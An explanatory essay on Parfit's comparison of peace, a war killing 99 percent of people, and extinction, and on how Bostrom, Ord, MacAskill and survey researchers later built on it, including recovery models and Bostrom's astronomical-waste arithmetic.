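# How Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill used Parfit's comparison of peace, 99 percent death and extinction

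## What did Parfit claim about human extinction in 1984?

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher and a fellow of All Souls College, Oxford. His first book appeared in 1984, and Dancy (2020) judges in *Derek Parfit* that it made him one of the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. In the last two pages of its main text, Parfit argued that human extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, philosophers who also worked at Oxford, later built on that argument in making the case for protecting humanity's long-run future, and they applied it to dangers Parfit had not mentioned, including artificial intelligence.

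In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. The 99 percent war is worse than peace, and the war that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He supposed, without citing a survey, that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

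### From a billion years to a fraction of a second

Parfit's claim depends on how far apart the three outcomes are in value, which a ranking alone doesn't show. A rough measure of value is enough. Earlier in the book, Parfit allowed only "rough or partial comparability" between outcomes with different populations, but a difference as large as the one he had in mind would show up even on a rough scale.

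Counting only deaths would reverse Parfit's ranking. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984. The 99 percent war would kill about 4.75 billion of them, and the war that kills everyone would kill 48 million more. The difference in deaths between peace and the 99 percent war is therefore 99 times the difference between that war and extinction. Something other than the deaths themselves must make extinction so much worse.

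Let L be the loss when everyone now alive dies, and let F be the value of all the history that would follow if some people survived. Suppose that the loss grows in proportion to the number of deaths. Suppose also that the survivors of the 99 percent war rebuild and go on to the same future that peace would have brought, a condition Parfit left unstated. The difference between peace and the 99 percent war is then 0.99L, and the difference between the 99 percent war and extinction is 0.01L + F. The second difference is greater when F is more than 0.98L, and very much greater when F is many times L.

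Parfit thought F was enormous because of how long civilization could last. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity does not destroy itself, those few thousand years may be a tiny part of civilized history. If that whole possible history were a day, he wrote, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far.

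Parfit's arithmetic is correct. If civilization is 5,000 years old, it has lasted 0.0005 percent of a billion years, and 0.0005 percent of the 86,400 seconds in a day is about 0.43 seconds. If it is 10,000 years old, the figure is 0.86 seconds. Even the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed would take up only about 26 seconds.

But the picture shows only how long human history might last, not how many people would live in those billion years or how well. A long history of misery would fill the day just as completely. To judge the value of that time, Parfit needed some view of what makes it worth having. He then stopped arguing in his own name and described two groups of people who would agree with him.

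### Two groups with opposed values

Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness minus misery. Parfit wrote that, for them, the badness of destroying mankind would lie in "the vast reduction of the possible sum of happiness". In the notation above, F is a sum over every future life, while L covers only the remainder of current lives. F is far larger than L if future lives are happy on balance, which Parfit took for granted.

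The other group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness. They value what Parfit, borrowing from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, called the "ideal goods", namely the sciences, the arts, and moral progress, meaning the continued advance towards a wholly just worldwide community. Extinction would prevent any further achievements of these kinds. On this view, the loss would be extreme because the highest achievements matter most and are still to come.

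The billion years matter more to utilitarians than to people who value the ideal goods. To a utilitarian, a future twice as long and equally happy is twice as good, because happiness adds up. Someone who cares mainly about the best that humanity ever achieves needs a future long enough to reach that peak, and Parfit placed the peak only in "future centuries". If it came in the year 3000, the remaining 999 million years would add comparatively little. The appeal to ideal goods therefore depends less on how long the Earth stays habitable than on a prediction about culture. A reader who doubts that anyone will surpass Bach or Shakespeare has less reason, as far as the arts go, to accept the conclusion.

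Parfit's best evidence for the forecast came from his own subject, ethics, which is why the comparison appears in the book's last numbered section, titled to suggest that human history and the history of ethics may both be just beginning. He opened the section by replying to people who think everything in ethics has already been said. Hardly anyone, he wrote, had made ethics a life's work without believing in a god: perhaps Buddha and Confucius, a few ancient Greeks and Romans, and later Hume and Sidgwick. After Sidgwick, most atheist philosophers studied the meaning of moral language rather than which outcomes are good or which acts are wrong. Many people had worked systematically on non-religious ethics only since about 1960, and he judged it the youngest and least advanced of the sciences.

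Parfit then made the comparison, described the two groups and returned to ethics. He wrote that there could be higher achievements in all the arts and sciences, but that progress could be greatest in ethics, the least advanced of them. Nobody could yet predict, he thought, whether people would come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics, and he ended the main text by saying that "it is not irrational to have high hopes". The extinction argument is therefore part of an argument about the prospects of moral philosophy. If ethics has barely started, that is some evidence that the best achievements lie ahead, and extinction would prevent them.

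### Why he offered no theory of his own

Parfit did not say which of the two groups he belonged to, if either. The reason may be that he had not found an answer to the question of how many people there should ever be. That question belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes the field as largely built on Parfit's insights. It is the subject of Part Four, the ninety pages on future generations before the concluding chapter. Parfit, in *The Non-Identity Problem* (1984), the chapter that opens Part Four, called the subject the most important part of moral theory, because the next few centuries will be the most important in human history. Thirty pages later he remarked that an answer to the question of how many people there should ever be might affect one's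 view about nuclear weapons.

The simplest candidate is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains a greater sum of well-being, whoever has it. This view would directly imply the verdict on extinction, but Parfit resisted it because of what else it implies. Ten billion people with excellent lives, worth 100 units each, have one trillion units of well-being in total. Two trillion people whose lives are worth one unit each have two trillion. On the total view, the larger population is therefore the better outcome, although every life in it is barely worth living. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion and compared it to milk, the greatest mass of which might be found in a heap of bottles that each contain a single drop.

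One way to reject Parfit's answer about the two wars is to take a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Parfit discussed a view of this kind that the philosopher Jan Narveson had advanced. On such a view, failing to create happy people is no loss, because there is nobody for whom it is worse. F then includes only what the living lose by having no successors. Unless that loss is very large, the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction.

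Parfit thought he had strong grounds for rejecting such views. Suppose that a community adopts a policy of using up its resources, so that life a few centuries later is much worse than it might have been. The policy also changes who has children with whom, and when. Parfit estimated that after three centuries everyone in the community would owe their existence to it. Nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet the effect is clearly bad. This Non-Identity Problem is a good reason to think that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Parfit concluded that, when two outcomes would have the same number of people, it is bad if those who live have a lower quality of life than others would have had in their place. That principle does not settle whether extinction, in which nobody lives at all, would be bad.

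Near the end of Part Four, Parfit imagined two futures that come closer to his argument about extinction. In one, people live extremely well for two thousand years, until a hotter Sun ends human history. In the other, they dig deep caves, and their descendants live underground for many thousands of years, with lives that are worth living but far less good than life on the surface. Parfit found it hard to believe that the existence of these descendants would be bad. This is a weaker claim than the one he went on to make about nuclear war, because someone could agree that the extra millennia are not bad and still think they add nothing. The argument about extinction works only if they add a great deal.

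Parfit used the name "Theory X" for the missing account of beneficence that would solve these problems together. It had to explain why depleting resources is bad even though it harms nobody, and it had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It also had to avoid an "Absurd Conclusion", which threatens theories that cap the value of extra happy lives but not the badness of extra suffering. Finally, it had to solve the Mere Addition Paradox, a chain of comparisons in which no step seems to make things worse, yet the last leads to something very like the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit wrote that he had failed to find Theory X but believed that others could succeed.

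In that position, Parfit could not derive a claim about extinction from his own theory, and he could hardly rest it on the total view after spending a chapter resisting that view. But he could show that people with opposed values would reach the claim anyway. This account of his reasoning is an inference, since Parfit did not explain his choice, but it fits the book. The claim is also consistent with rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion, because one can refuse to trade very good lives for a larger number of poor ones and still think a long and good history far better than none.

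Still, utilitarians and admirers of the ideal goods both accept that an outcome can be very much worse though it is worse for no one, because they count happiness or discoveries whose absence nobody would suffer. Nothing on the book's last two pages would persuade people who deny this. Nor would those pages persuade someone who ranks outcomes by the average quality of all the lives ever lived, because a billion more years of equally good lives would leave the average unchanged. Parfit argued against both positions in Part Four, but without Theory X he had no complete alternative to them.

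### Sidgwick and Schell

The utilitarian reasoning was more than a century old. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) called it arbitrary to ignore the pleasure of any sentient being. He also distinguished total from average happiness, and how bad a utilitarian thinks extinction would be depends on which of the two they value. Parfit credited him with the view that the destruction of mankind would be "by far the greatest of all conceivable crimes", but gave no page reference.

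The American journalist Jonathan Schell was a nearer predecessor. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) asked readers to imagine two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear holocaust kills most people, but a few million survive and perhaps one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so the species ends without anyone dying early. Schell wanted to separate two losses that a nuclear war might cause together: the deaths of the living and the loss of all future generations, which he thought "in a sense even huger". He called the end of the species a "second death". His sterilisation case isolates the loss of the future more cleanly than Parfit's comparison does, because it involves no killing. But Parfit has the advantage of asking directly how the two losses compare in size.

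It is unclear whether Parfit took the idea from Schell. Parfit's bibliography lists Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, but his endnotes give no source for the comparison. Jeff McMahan, who helped compile the bibliography, had reviewed the book two years earlier in *The End of the Future* (McMahan 1982), where he wrote of its profound impact on public thinking about the nuclear danger. The entry may therefore reflect McMahan's reading as much as Parfit's. Parfit warned in his acknowledgements that, because of his weak memory and poor notes, he was certain to have presented other people's arguments as his own.

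### Chances, duties and other catastrophes

Schell went further than Parfit on risk. He reasoned that the stake in extinction is, humanly speaking, infinite, and that a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that once people learn a nuclear holocaust might end the species, they have no right to gamble and should treat the possibility as if it were a certainty. Parfit's two pages on extinction contain no probabilities and no such rule. He had listed the neglect of small chances among "five mistakes in moral mathematics" in an earlier chapter, but he did not return to the point in those two pages.

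Parfit's argument has a gap because he didn't address probability. He wrote that past civilization "may be" a tiny fraction of the whole, and that the difference between the two wars "may thus be" all the rest of history. Yet he concluded, without that hedge, that the difference *is* very much greater. To get from "may" to "is", he needed to show that the long future is likely or weigh its value by its probability, and he did neither.

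Parfit also did not tell anyone what to do. He used the word "crime", which describes an act, but he attributed it to Sidgwick. His own claim was about which outcome is worse, and earlier in the book he had distinguished the goodness of outcomes from the moral goodness of acts. How much people ought to give up to make extinction less likely also depends on how much their efforts would lower the risk and what else they could do with the same effort.

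When Parfit discussed extinction, he considered only humanity's future on Earth. His billion years are how long the planet would remain habitable, and in the futures he imagined, people respond to a hotter Sun by digging caves rather than by leaving. In an endnote to his chapters on personal identity, he cited the physicist Freeman Dyson's argument that life could continue for ever in an expanding universe if it could migrate from organic to inorganic bodies. He did not use this argument when he discussed extinction, and he did not mention settling other worlds. He also did not discuss disasters that humanity survives but that ruin its future, such as a permanent tyranny or a collapse without recovery. The only catastrophe with survivors that he considered is the war that kills 99 percent of people, which he presented as less bad than extinction. He named nuclear weapons as the only means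 of destruction and did not mention artificial intelligence.

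## What must be true of the survivors for the comparison to hold?

Parfit's ranking depends on how likely the survivors of the 99 percent war are to rebuild, which he took for granted. If they die out within a century, or if their descendants farm for a million years without regaining science or cities, the 99 percent war also destroys most of what Parfit valued, and killing the last 1 percent adds much less to the loss.

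### How likely recovery has to be

Let V be the value of the long future, q the chance that the survivors of the 99 percent war recover and have that future, and N the loss from the deaths in that war. Suppose for the moment that peace makes V certain. The expected loss in going from peace to the 99 percent war is then (1 − q)V + N. The expected loss in going from that war to extinction is about qV, because extinction removes the survivors' chance of recovery. Extinction also kills the survivors, but that loss is tiny compared with V.

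The step to extinction is the greater loss when q is more than 1/2 + N/2V. If V is thousands of times N, N/2V is close to zero, so q has to be more than about one half.

If q is 0.9, going from peace to the 99 percent war loses 0.1V + N, and going from that war to extinction loses 0.9V, about nine times as much. If q is 0.3, the losses are 0.7V + N and 0.3V, so Parfit's ranking fails and the 99 percent war loses most of the value that extinction would. Parfit called the second difference "very much greater", which requires q to be well above 0.5, because at q = 0.6 the second loss is only 1.5 times the first.

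If q, the chance that survivors recover, is low, the 99 percent war is worse, but extinction is as bad as before. Someone who doubts that survivors would recover can care about the long future as much as Parfit did, and will fear very large wars for the same reason Parfit feared extinction.

How long recovery takes hardly matters on this scale. In the online *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill cites an estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for humans for about 1.3 billion years, but adopts a more cautious figure of 500 million. A recovery that took 10,000 years would use up 0.002 percent of the shorter period. The quality and size of the recovered world matter much more. If recovery were guaranteed but led to a future only half as good as the one peace would have brought, it would have the same expected value as an even chance of full recovery.

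Peace does not guarantee V either. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If p is the chance that peace leads to the long future, the two losses become (p − q)V + N and qV, and q needs to be above only about p/2 for the second loss to be larger. If p is 5/6, this threshold is about 0.42.

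A rebuilt civilisation would face dangers too, so this test is no easier for Parfit's claim to pass. Suppose the survivors have a 90 percent chance of rebuilding, and their descendants then face the same one-in-six risk. Then q is 0.75, the two losses are about 0.08V and 0.75V, and the ratio is nine to one again. If the rebuilt world were more dangerous, with a risk of one in three, q would fall to 0.6 and the ratio to about 2.6 to one. The chance of rebuilding must therefore still exceed one half if the later dangers are equal, and the threshold is higher if the rebuilt world is more dangerous.

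The essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* measures the loss from a lesser catastrophe as a fraction of the loss from extinction. If the deaths themselves are negligible beside V, Parfit's ranking holds when the loss from the 99 percent war is less than half the loss from extinction. The essay also criticises the little research on such catastrophes for rarely looking beyond the chance of eventual "recovery" to what would happen afterwards.

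### What the survivors would have to work with

Few people have studied recovery. In *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours remarked that no university has a department for the subject, and that governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which almost everyone is dead. Rodriguez, who wrote a series of articles on recovery, may have spent the most time on the question. She thought that some people would probably survive a global catastrophe, but recovery requires much more than survival.

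MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to the collapse of civilisation, meaning the loss of the ability to make most industrial technology. A Happier World, which makes videos about the book, broadly summarised the chapter in a script. If 99 percent of people died now, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC, but they would be far better placed than people were then. Some machines, tools and buildings would remain, and the survivors could take the machines apart to learn how to make new ones. They would have access to humanity's knowledge, and some of them would know how to farm or would have worked as engineers or chemists. A Happier World concludes that humanity would probably recover, though it might take centuries.

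Some historical evidence supports this. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, yet Europe's population returned to its earlier level within two centuries. In Hiroshima, the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 percent of the buildings, but some trains were running within days, and the population recovered within a decade. Rome took much longer, 1,400 years, to pass its ancient peak, but even that is very short compared with 500 million years.

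But none of these disasters came close to killing 99 percent of people everywhere. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and the plague left tools and buildings intact. According to the script, no collapse in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population. The closest regional case is the Americas, where European diseases may have killed as much as 90 percent of the local population, according to Wiblin and colleagues. Colonists followed the diseases, so we can't tell from that case how the survivors would have rebuilt on their own.

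Fuel is the most serious obstacle in the script. Survivors would probably need coal before they could make solar panels or wind turbines again, and people are using up the coal that is easiest to reach. Without that coal, 80 million people would struggle greatly to industrialise. The chance of recovery depends partly on how much coal the world burns before any catastrophe.

Knowledge could be scarcer than the script implies. If a war spared people at random, 1 percent of the world's chemists and engineers would live, but a nuclear war would do the most damage to the cities where they work. Manuals would also be of little use to survivors who could not obtain the materials they call for.

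In a passage from the chapter quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill found it hard to see how severe warming could lead directly to collapse. He expected farming to suffer in the tropics, but temperate regions to be less badly damaged and frozen land to open up at higher latitudes. This argument relies on rich countries being able to adapt, so it applies much less well to 80 million people trying to farm in a damaged climate with no rich countries left.

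According to a review of *The Precipice* in the science magazine Undark (2020), Ord, too, did not expect even a severe pandemic to end civilisation, because enough people would survive to rebuild. The reviewer wondered how many would have to die before there was no hope of rebuilding. Ord and MacAskill both treat a collapse without recovery as a catastrophe of the same kind as extinction, so neither takes recovery for granted.

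Survivors would also have to get through the recovery. The world's population took about 4,500 years to grow from 80 million to 8 billion. The essay *Population After a Catastrophe* warns that recovery through slow growth would be long and risky. Natural dangers alone would probably not stop it. Ord reasoned in the interview that because humans have lasted some 2,000 centuries, the natural risk of extinction is probably below one in 2,000 per century, which comes to about 2 percent over 4,500 years. The greater danger would come from what the old civilisation left behind, such as weapons or engineered diseases, and from whatever the new one invented.

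The comparison also depends on what kind of world would recover. Haydn Belfield, who had written a book chapter on collapse, commented on the A Happier World script that permanent collapse was unlikely but possible. He thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse for later progress than today's. *Population After a Catastrophe* likewise argues that a recovered world would probably have very different values, and that humanity would be less likely to settle other worlds. Those values need not be worse, though. In a discussion of another essay, *Irrecoverable collapse*, one commenter asked why a recovered world should be more prone to global totalitarianism than the present one. Nobody has a good answer, and q has to include this uncertainty as well as the doubts about coal.

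### Would the population grow back?

Most of these arguments assume that the survivors would have enough children to restore the population. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) questioned this. They started from Parfit's three outcomes and called the assumption that any fall in population short of extinction is temporary "Recovery". They then examined what three models of fertility imply.

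In one model, social norms determine how many children people have. Survivors then have families of the usual size, and a population that loses half its members stays half as large as it would have been. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Each survivor has more land and a higher income, so people have more children until the population returns to its old limit. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use for modern societies, higher wages have opposing effects on family size, because parents can afford more children but lose more pay by taking time to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13 percent, but a larger loss grows over time. Of the three models, only the Malthusian one clearly supports Recovery.

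The problem is worse if a catastrophe destroys buildings and machines in the same proportion as people. Each survivor then has as much capital as before, so wages and wealth per person stay the same, which gives nobody a reason to have a larger family. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half the capital. In the economic models where people can replace all capital, the population stays at half its prewar size permanently.

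If the same were true of a war that killed 99 percent of people, the population would stay 99 percent smaller. A utilitarian who adds up happy lives would then reverse Parfit's ranking, because going from peace to the war would lose about 0.99V, while going from the war to extinction would lose only 0.01V. Counting deaths alone gives the same 99 to 1 ratio.

The argument appeared in 2025 as the chapter *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* in *Essays on Longtermism*. In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie concluded that the case for giving extinction special priority depends on survivors recovering at least partially, and that the models don't guarantee this recovery.

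That conclusion is sound, but a permanent fall of 99 percent is hard to believe. Alexandrie and Eden point out that economists broadly consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility, which fell as incomes rose. But survivors who had lost industry would no longer live in a modern economy, and a war that wrecked cities would leave much of the world's farmland in place. A population that grows by an average of only 0.1 percent a year will increase a hundredfold in 4,500 years. Alexandrie and Eden also doubt that the Barro-Becker model would hold indefinitely, as it would more or less have to for the losses they describe to be permanent.

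Extinction would still be an immense loss if the survivors recovered only partially. MacAskill calculates in the *End Notes* that a population a tenth the size of today's, lasting a million years, would live 775 trillion years in total, about 200 times as many as all humans have lived so far. In that case, though, the fall to a tenth would have been a greater loss than extinction.

People who value Sidgwick's "ideal goods" have less reason to fear a smaller population. England had only about four million people when Shakespeare was writing. People who hold this view might think that 80 million survivors with universities and free inquiry would keep most of what matters, but that ten billion people under a regime that suppressed science and art would not.

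### Do most people disagree with Parfit?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess that most people would disagree with him about which difference is greater. They first surveyed 183 Americans, 78 percent of whom called human extinction bad. On average, respondents expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse.

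The main experiment had 1,251 participants in Britain. Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater.

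Each participant saw one of five versions. The control version gave only the death tolls. Another replaced people with zebras, and a third had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them, much as in Schell's thought experiment. A fourth asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could have a long future if some people survived but none if everyone died. The last described a future with no war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct.

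Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of those asked who agreed with Parfit that the step to extinction is the greater difference.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
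|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not run | not run |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not run | not run |
| Long-term consequences | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not run | not run |
| Very good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

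Parfit correctly guessed that most people would disagree with him about which difference is greater. More than three quarters of the British and American control groups did, even though the lower death toll made this result less likely. The first 80 percent of deaths outnumber the last 20 percent by only four to one, and recovery seems more likely when 20 percent of people survive.

Schubert and colleagues explain this partly by people's strong feelings for the victims. Agreement with Parfit rose in both countries when the victims were zebras, which supports this explanation. The sterilisation version gives weaker support, because agreement doubled in Britain but the smaller rise in the United States was not statistically significant (p = 0.059). Even with no deaths, 53 percent of the British participants and 71 percent of the Americans thought sterilising the first 80 percent made the greater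 difference. Some may have been thinking of the living people who would be unable to have children.

Their other explanation is that people do not think about the long term unless something prompts them to. A short reminder roughly doubled agreement in both countries. The reminder put the words "the long-term consequences" in bold, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. It also told participants that the survivors might recover, which the control version did not. Someone who assumed that a world that lost 80 percent of its people would never recover could share all of Parfit's values and still disagree with him about which of the two differences is greater.

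In the version with a very good future, humanity "eventually recovers to its original size" and then lives for a very long time in a world better than today's "in every conceivable way". In the terms used above, q is 1 and V is enormous. Schubert and colleagues attribute the increase in agreement over the reminder version to the quality of the future. That is probably part of the reason, but recovery also went from possible to certain. None of the five versions combined certain recovery with an ordinary future, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

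Much of the disagreement with Parfit therefore seems to concern what would happen after the catastrophe. But even with recovery certain and a wonderful future guaranteed, a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans found the first difference greater. A person-affecting view would lead to that answer, though the participants were not asked for their reasons.

The people committed to reducing existential risk agreed with Parfit without any prompt. But Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and related online groups, where many had probably seen the argument before, so their answers are weak evidence that careful thought leads to Parfit's view. Members of the public who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were also somewhat more likely to agree with him, but this is only a correlation, and it was weaker in the United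 States than in Britain.

### Where the public ranks extinction

More recent surveys confirm that most people think extinction would be bad, but they did not repeat the comparison of three outcomes. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In each sample, between 66 and 70 percent of people called extinction within the next century bad, and fewer than 10 percent called it good.

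Participants' priorities depended on how Coleman and colleagues asked the question. When it mentioned no other issue, 63 percent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked reducing that risk among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

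This was not because people thought extinction too unlikely to consider. The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent before preventing extinction became the top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15 and 40 percent.

Researchers tried to change those priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants began by considering a risk to a city of one million people, which was meant to show how much more is at stake in extinction. The median chance of extinction they required before making it the top priority fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but they gave it no more priority over other issues than the control group did. In the second, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size.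 Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the control group.

These results bear only indirectly on Parfit's claim. A person can think extinction far worse than any other catastrophe and still put healthcare first, because helping the sick is more certain to do good, or because people who are suffering now seem to have a stronger claim to help. When Coleman and colleagues gave participants a list of reasons why extinction would be bad, the reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying.

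## When did Bostrom begin to quote Parfit, and what did he calculate from the passage?

Bostrom published the core of his case for reducing the risk of extinction in 2003, in a paper that never names Parfit. In his 2013 paper on the subject, he quotes Parfit's two pages at length and then multiplies Parfit's billion years by a population.

### Who used the passage before 2013

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), published two years after *Reasons and Persons*, McMahan argued that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to continue deterrence. He thought that disarmament would make nuclear war less likely and Soviet domination somewhat more likely, and he accepted this trade-off mainly because a nuclear war might end the species. His argument relied on the Non-Identity Problem. Soviet rule would change who was born, so hardly anyone in the far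 future could complain that it had made them worse off. Any reason to spare future people from Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, and from an impersonal point of view it matters more that future people exist at all than that they avoid Soviet rule. McMahan thanked Parfit for written comments, but his main text does not use the comparison between killing 99 percent of people and killing everyone.

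McMahan also found a problem that recurs in Bostrom's calculations. Suppose settling a second planet would double the number of people who ever live. If extinction were bad only because it denied life to people who would have enjoyed it, leaving that planet empty would be just as bad. McMahan thought extinction was far worse, because living people would also lose much of the meaning in their lives and human culture would stop developing.

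Bostrom set out the idea of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He made a distinction similar to Parfit's, between disasters from which humanity could recover and disasters that would destroy or permanently cripple it. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be recoverable. But for further work on the ethics of extinction, he referred readers to a chapter of *The End of the World* (1996) by the Canadian philosopher John Leslie. The footnotes to his next paper on the subject, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), refer mostly to physicists, futurists and his own work, and none mentions Parfit.

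In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk research, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the field's first wave to transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. They connect a second wave, after 2009, with longtermism and the effective altruism movement. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 fit the first wave, because he was writing about what advanced technology could do for humanity and what might prevent it. He may well have known Parfit's book by then, but nothing in his 2003 paper shows that he took the argument from it.

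Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact large enough to end humanity, and counted the value of all future lives as part of the benefit. His references include Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, Leslie's book and Bostrom's 2002 paper, but the list alone doesn't show which of Parfit's arguments he used.

Bostrom was quoting the comparison by 2012 at the latest, in the preprint of *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which the journal *Global Policy* published the next year. He may have added it somewhat earlier. A forum post, *Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity"* (2011), linked to a draft from December of that year, which he had rewritten from a still earlier one called "The Concept of Existential Risk". Blogs were also quoting the passage by 2012.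 In November of that year, Reflective Disequilibrium's *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012) opened with it to introduce questions for the scientist Luke Oman about whether a nuclear winter could kill everyone.

### Ten million years of delay for one percentage point of risk

Bostrom began his 2003 paper with a different question from Parfit's, asking what humanity loses by taking longer to settle other stars, which burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it contains about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars.

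Bostrom assumed that a computer could simulate a human brain closely enough to have experiences like a person's. By the estimates he used, a computer built with advanced technology and powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. One star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster could support 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

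Bostrom's second estimate counts only biological humans, for readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³. Every second of delay would then mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom argued from these numbers that a utilitarian should put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of speeding up technology, although the numbers seem to favor speed above all else. His reason was that humanity might never settle the stars at all. An existential catastrophe would lose all of the remaining future, whereas a delay would lose only part of it.

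Suppose that the resources of space stay usable for T years and humanity has a probability P of eventually settling there. If humanity succeeds, a delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the future, so the expected loss is Pd/T. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point gains 0.01. The gain equals the loss when d = 0.01T/P. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if T is only one billion and P is 1, d is ten million years. If P is lower, the acceptable delay is longer. This explains Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" for a single percentage point.

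The number of stars does not appear in that formula because it multiplies the cost of delay and the benefit of safety equally, and so cancels out. The comparison between them depends on how long the future could last, and one percent of Parfit's billion years on Earth is also ten million years. A utilitarian could have drawn much the same lesson from Parfit's passage in 1984 without estimating the number of stars.

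Bostrom concluded that even the slightest effect on the chance of eventual colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing, which is too strong if taken literally. If T is one billion years, lowering the risk by a trillionth of a percentage point is worth about five minutes of delay, so a project that brought colonisation forward by a day would do more good. To outweigh a year's delay, an action has to lower the risk by about one ten-millionth of a percentage point. That is still a very small reduction, so Bostrom's conclusion holds in practice for anyone who can measurably reduce the risk.

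He also wrote that the conclusion could still hold if future goods were discounted somewhat, meaning that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. But the discount would have to be very small. At 1 percent a year, each year of delay reduces the value of everything that follows by about 1 percent. If success is otherwise nearly certain, reducing the risk by one percentage point is then worth about one year of delay instead of ten million.

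Bostrom's argument was mainly for utilitarians, but he thought that many other people should accept it. The conclusion also follows for someone who believes that a good life consists of friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure, provided that these goods add up across people and time. Even a partly additive theory is enough, such as one that also values diversity, which might grow more slowly than the population. Parfit's appeal to the ideal goods is broader, because his second group values the highest achievements in science and art, and ten trillion more people who appreciate music would not mean ten trillion more achievements on the level of Bach's.

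### Why people now alive might prefer speed

Bostrom next considered utilitarians who take a person-affecting view, on which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will come to exist. On this view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. If nobody now alive will live to benefit from the settlement of space, six billion people would each lose an average of about 40 years in a sudden extinction, or 240 billion years in total. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 2.4 billion years, as much as preventing 60 million such early deaths. Bostrom thought this made extinction a very important concern, in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, but no longer an overriding one.

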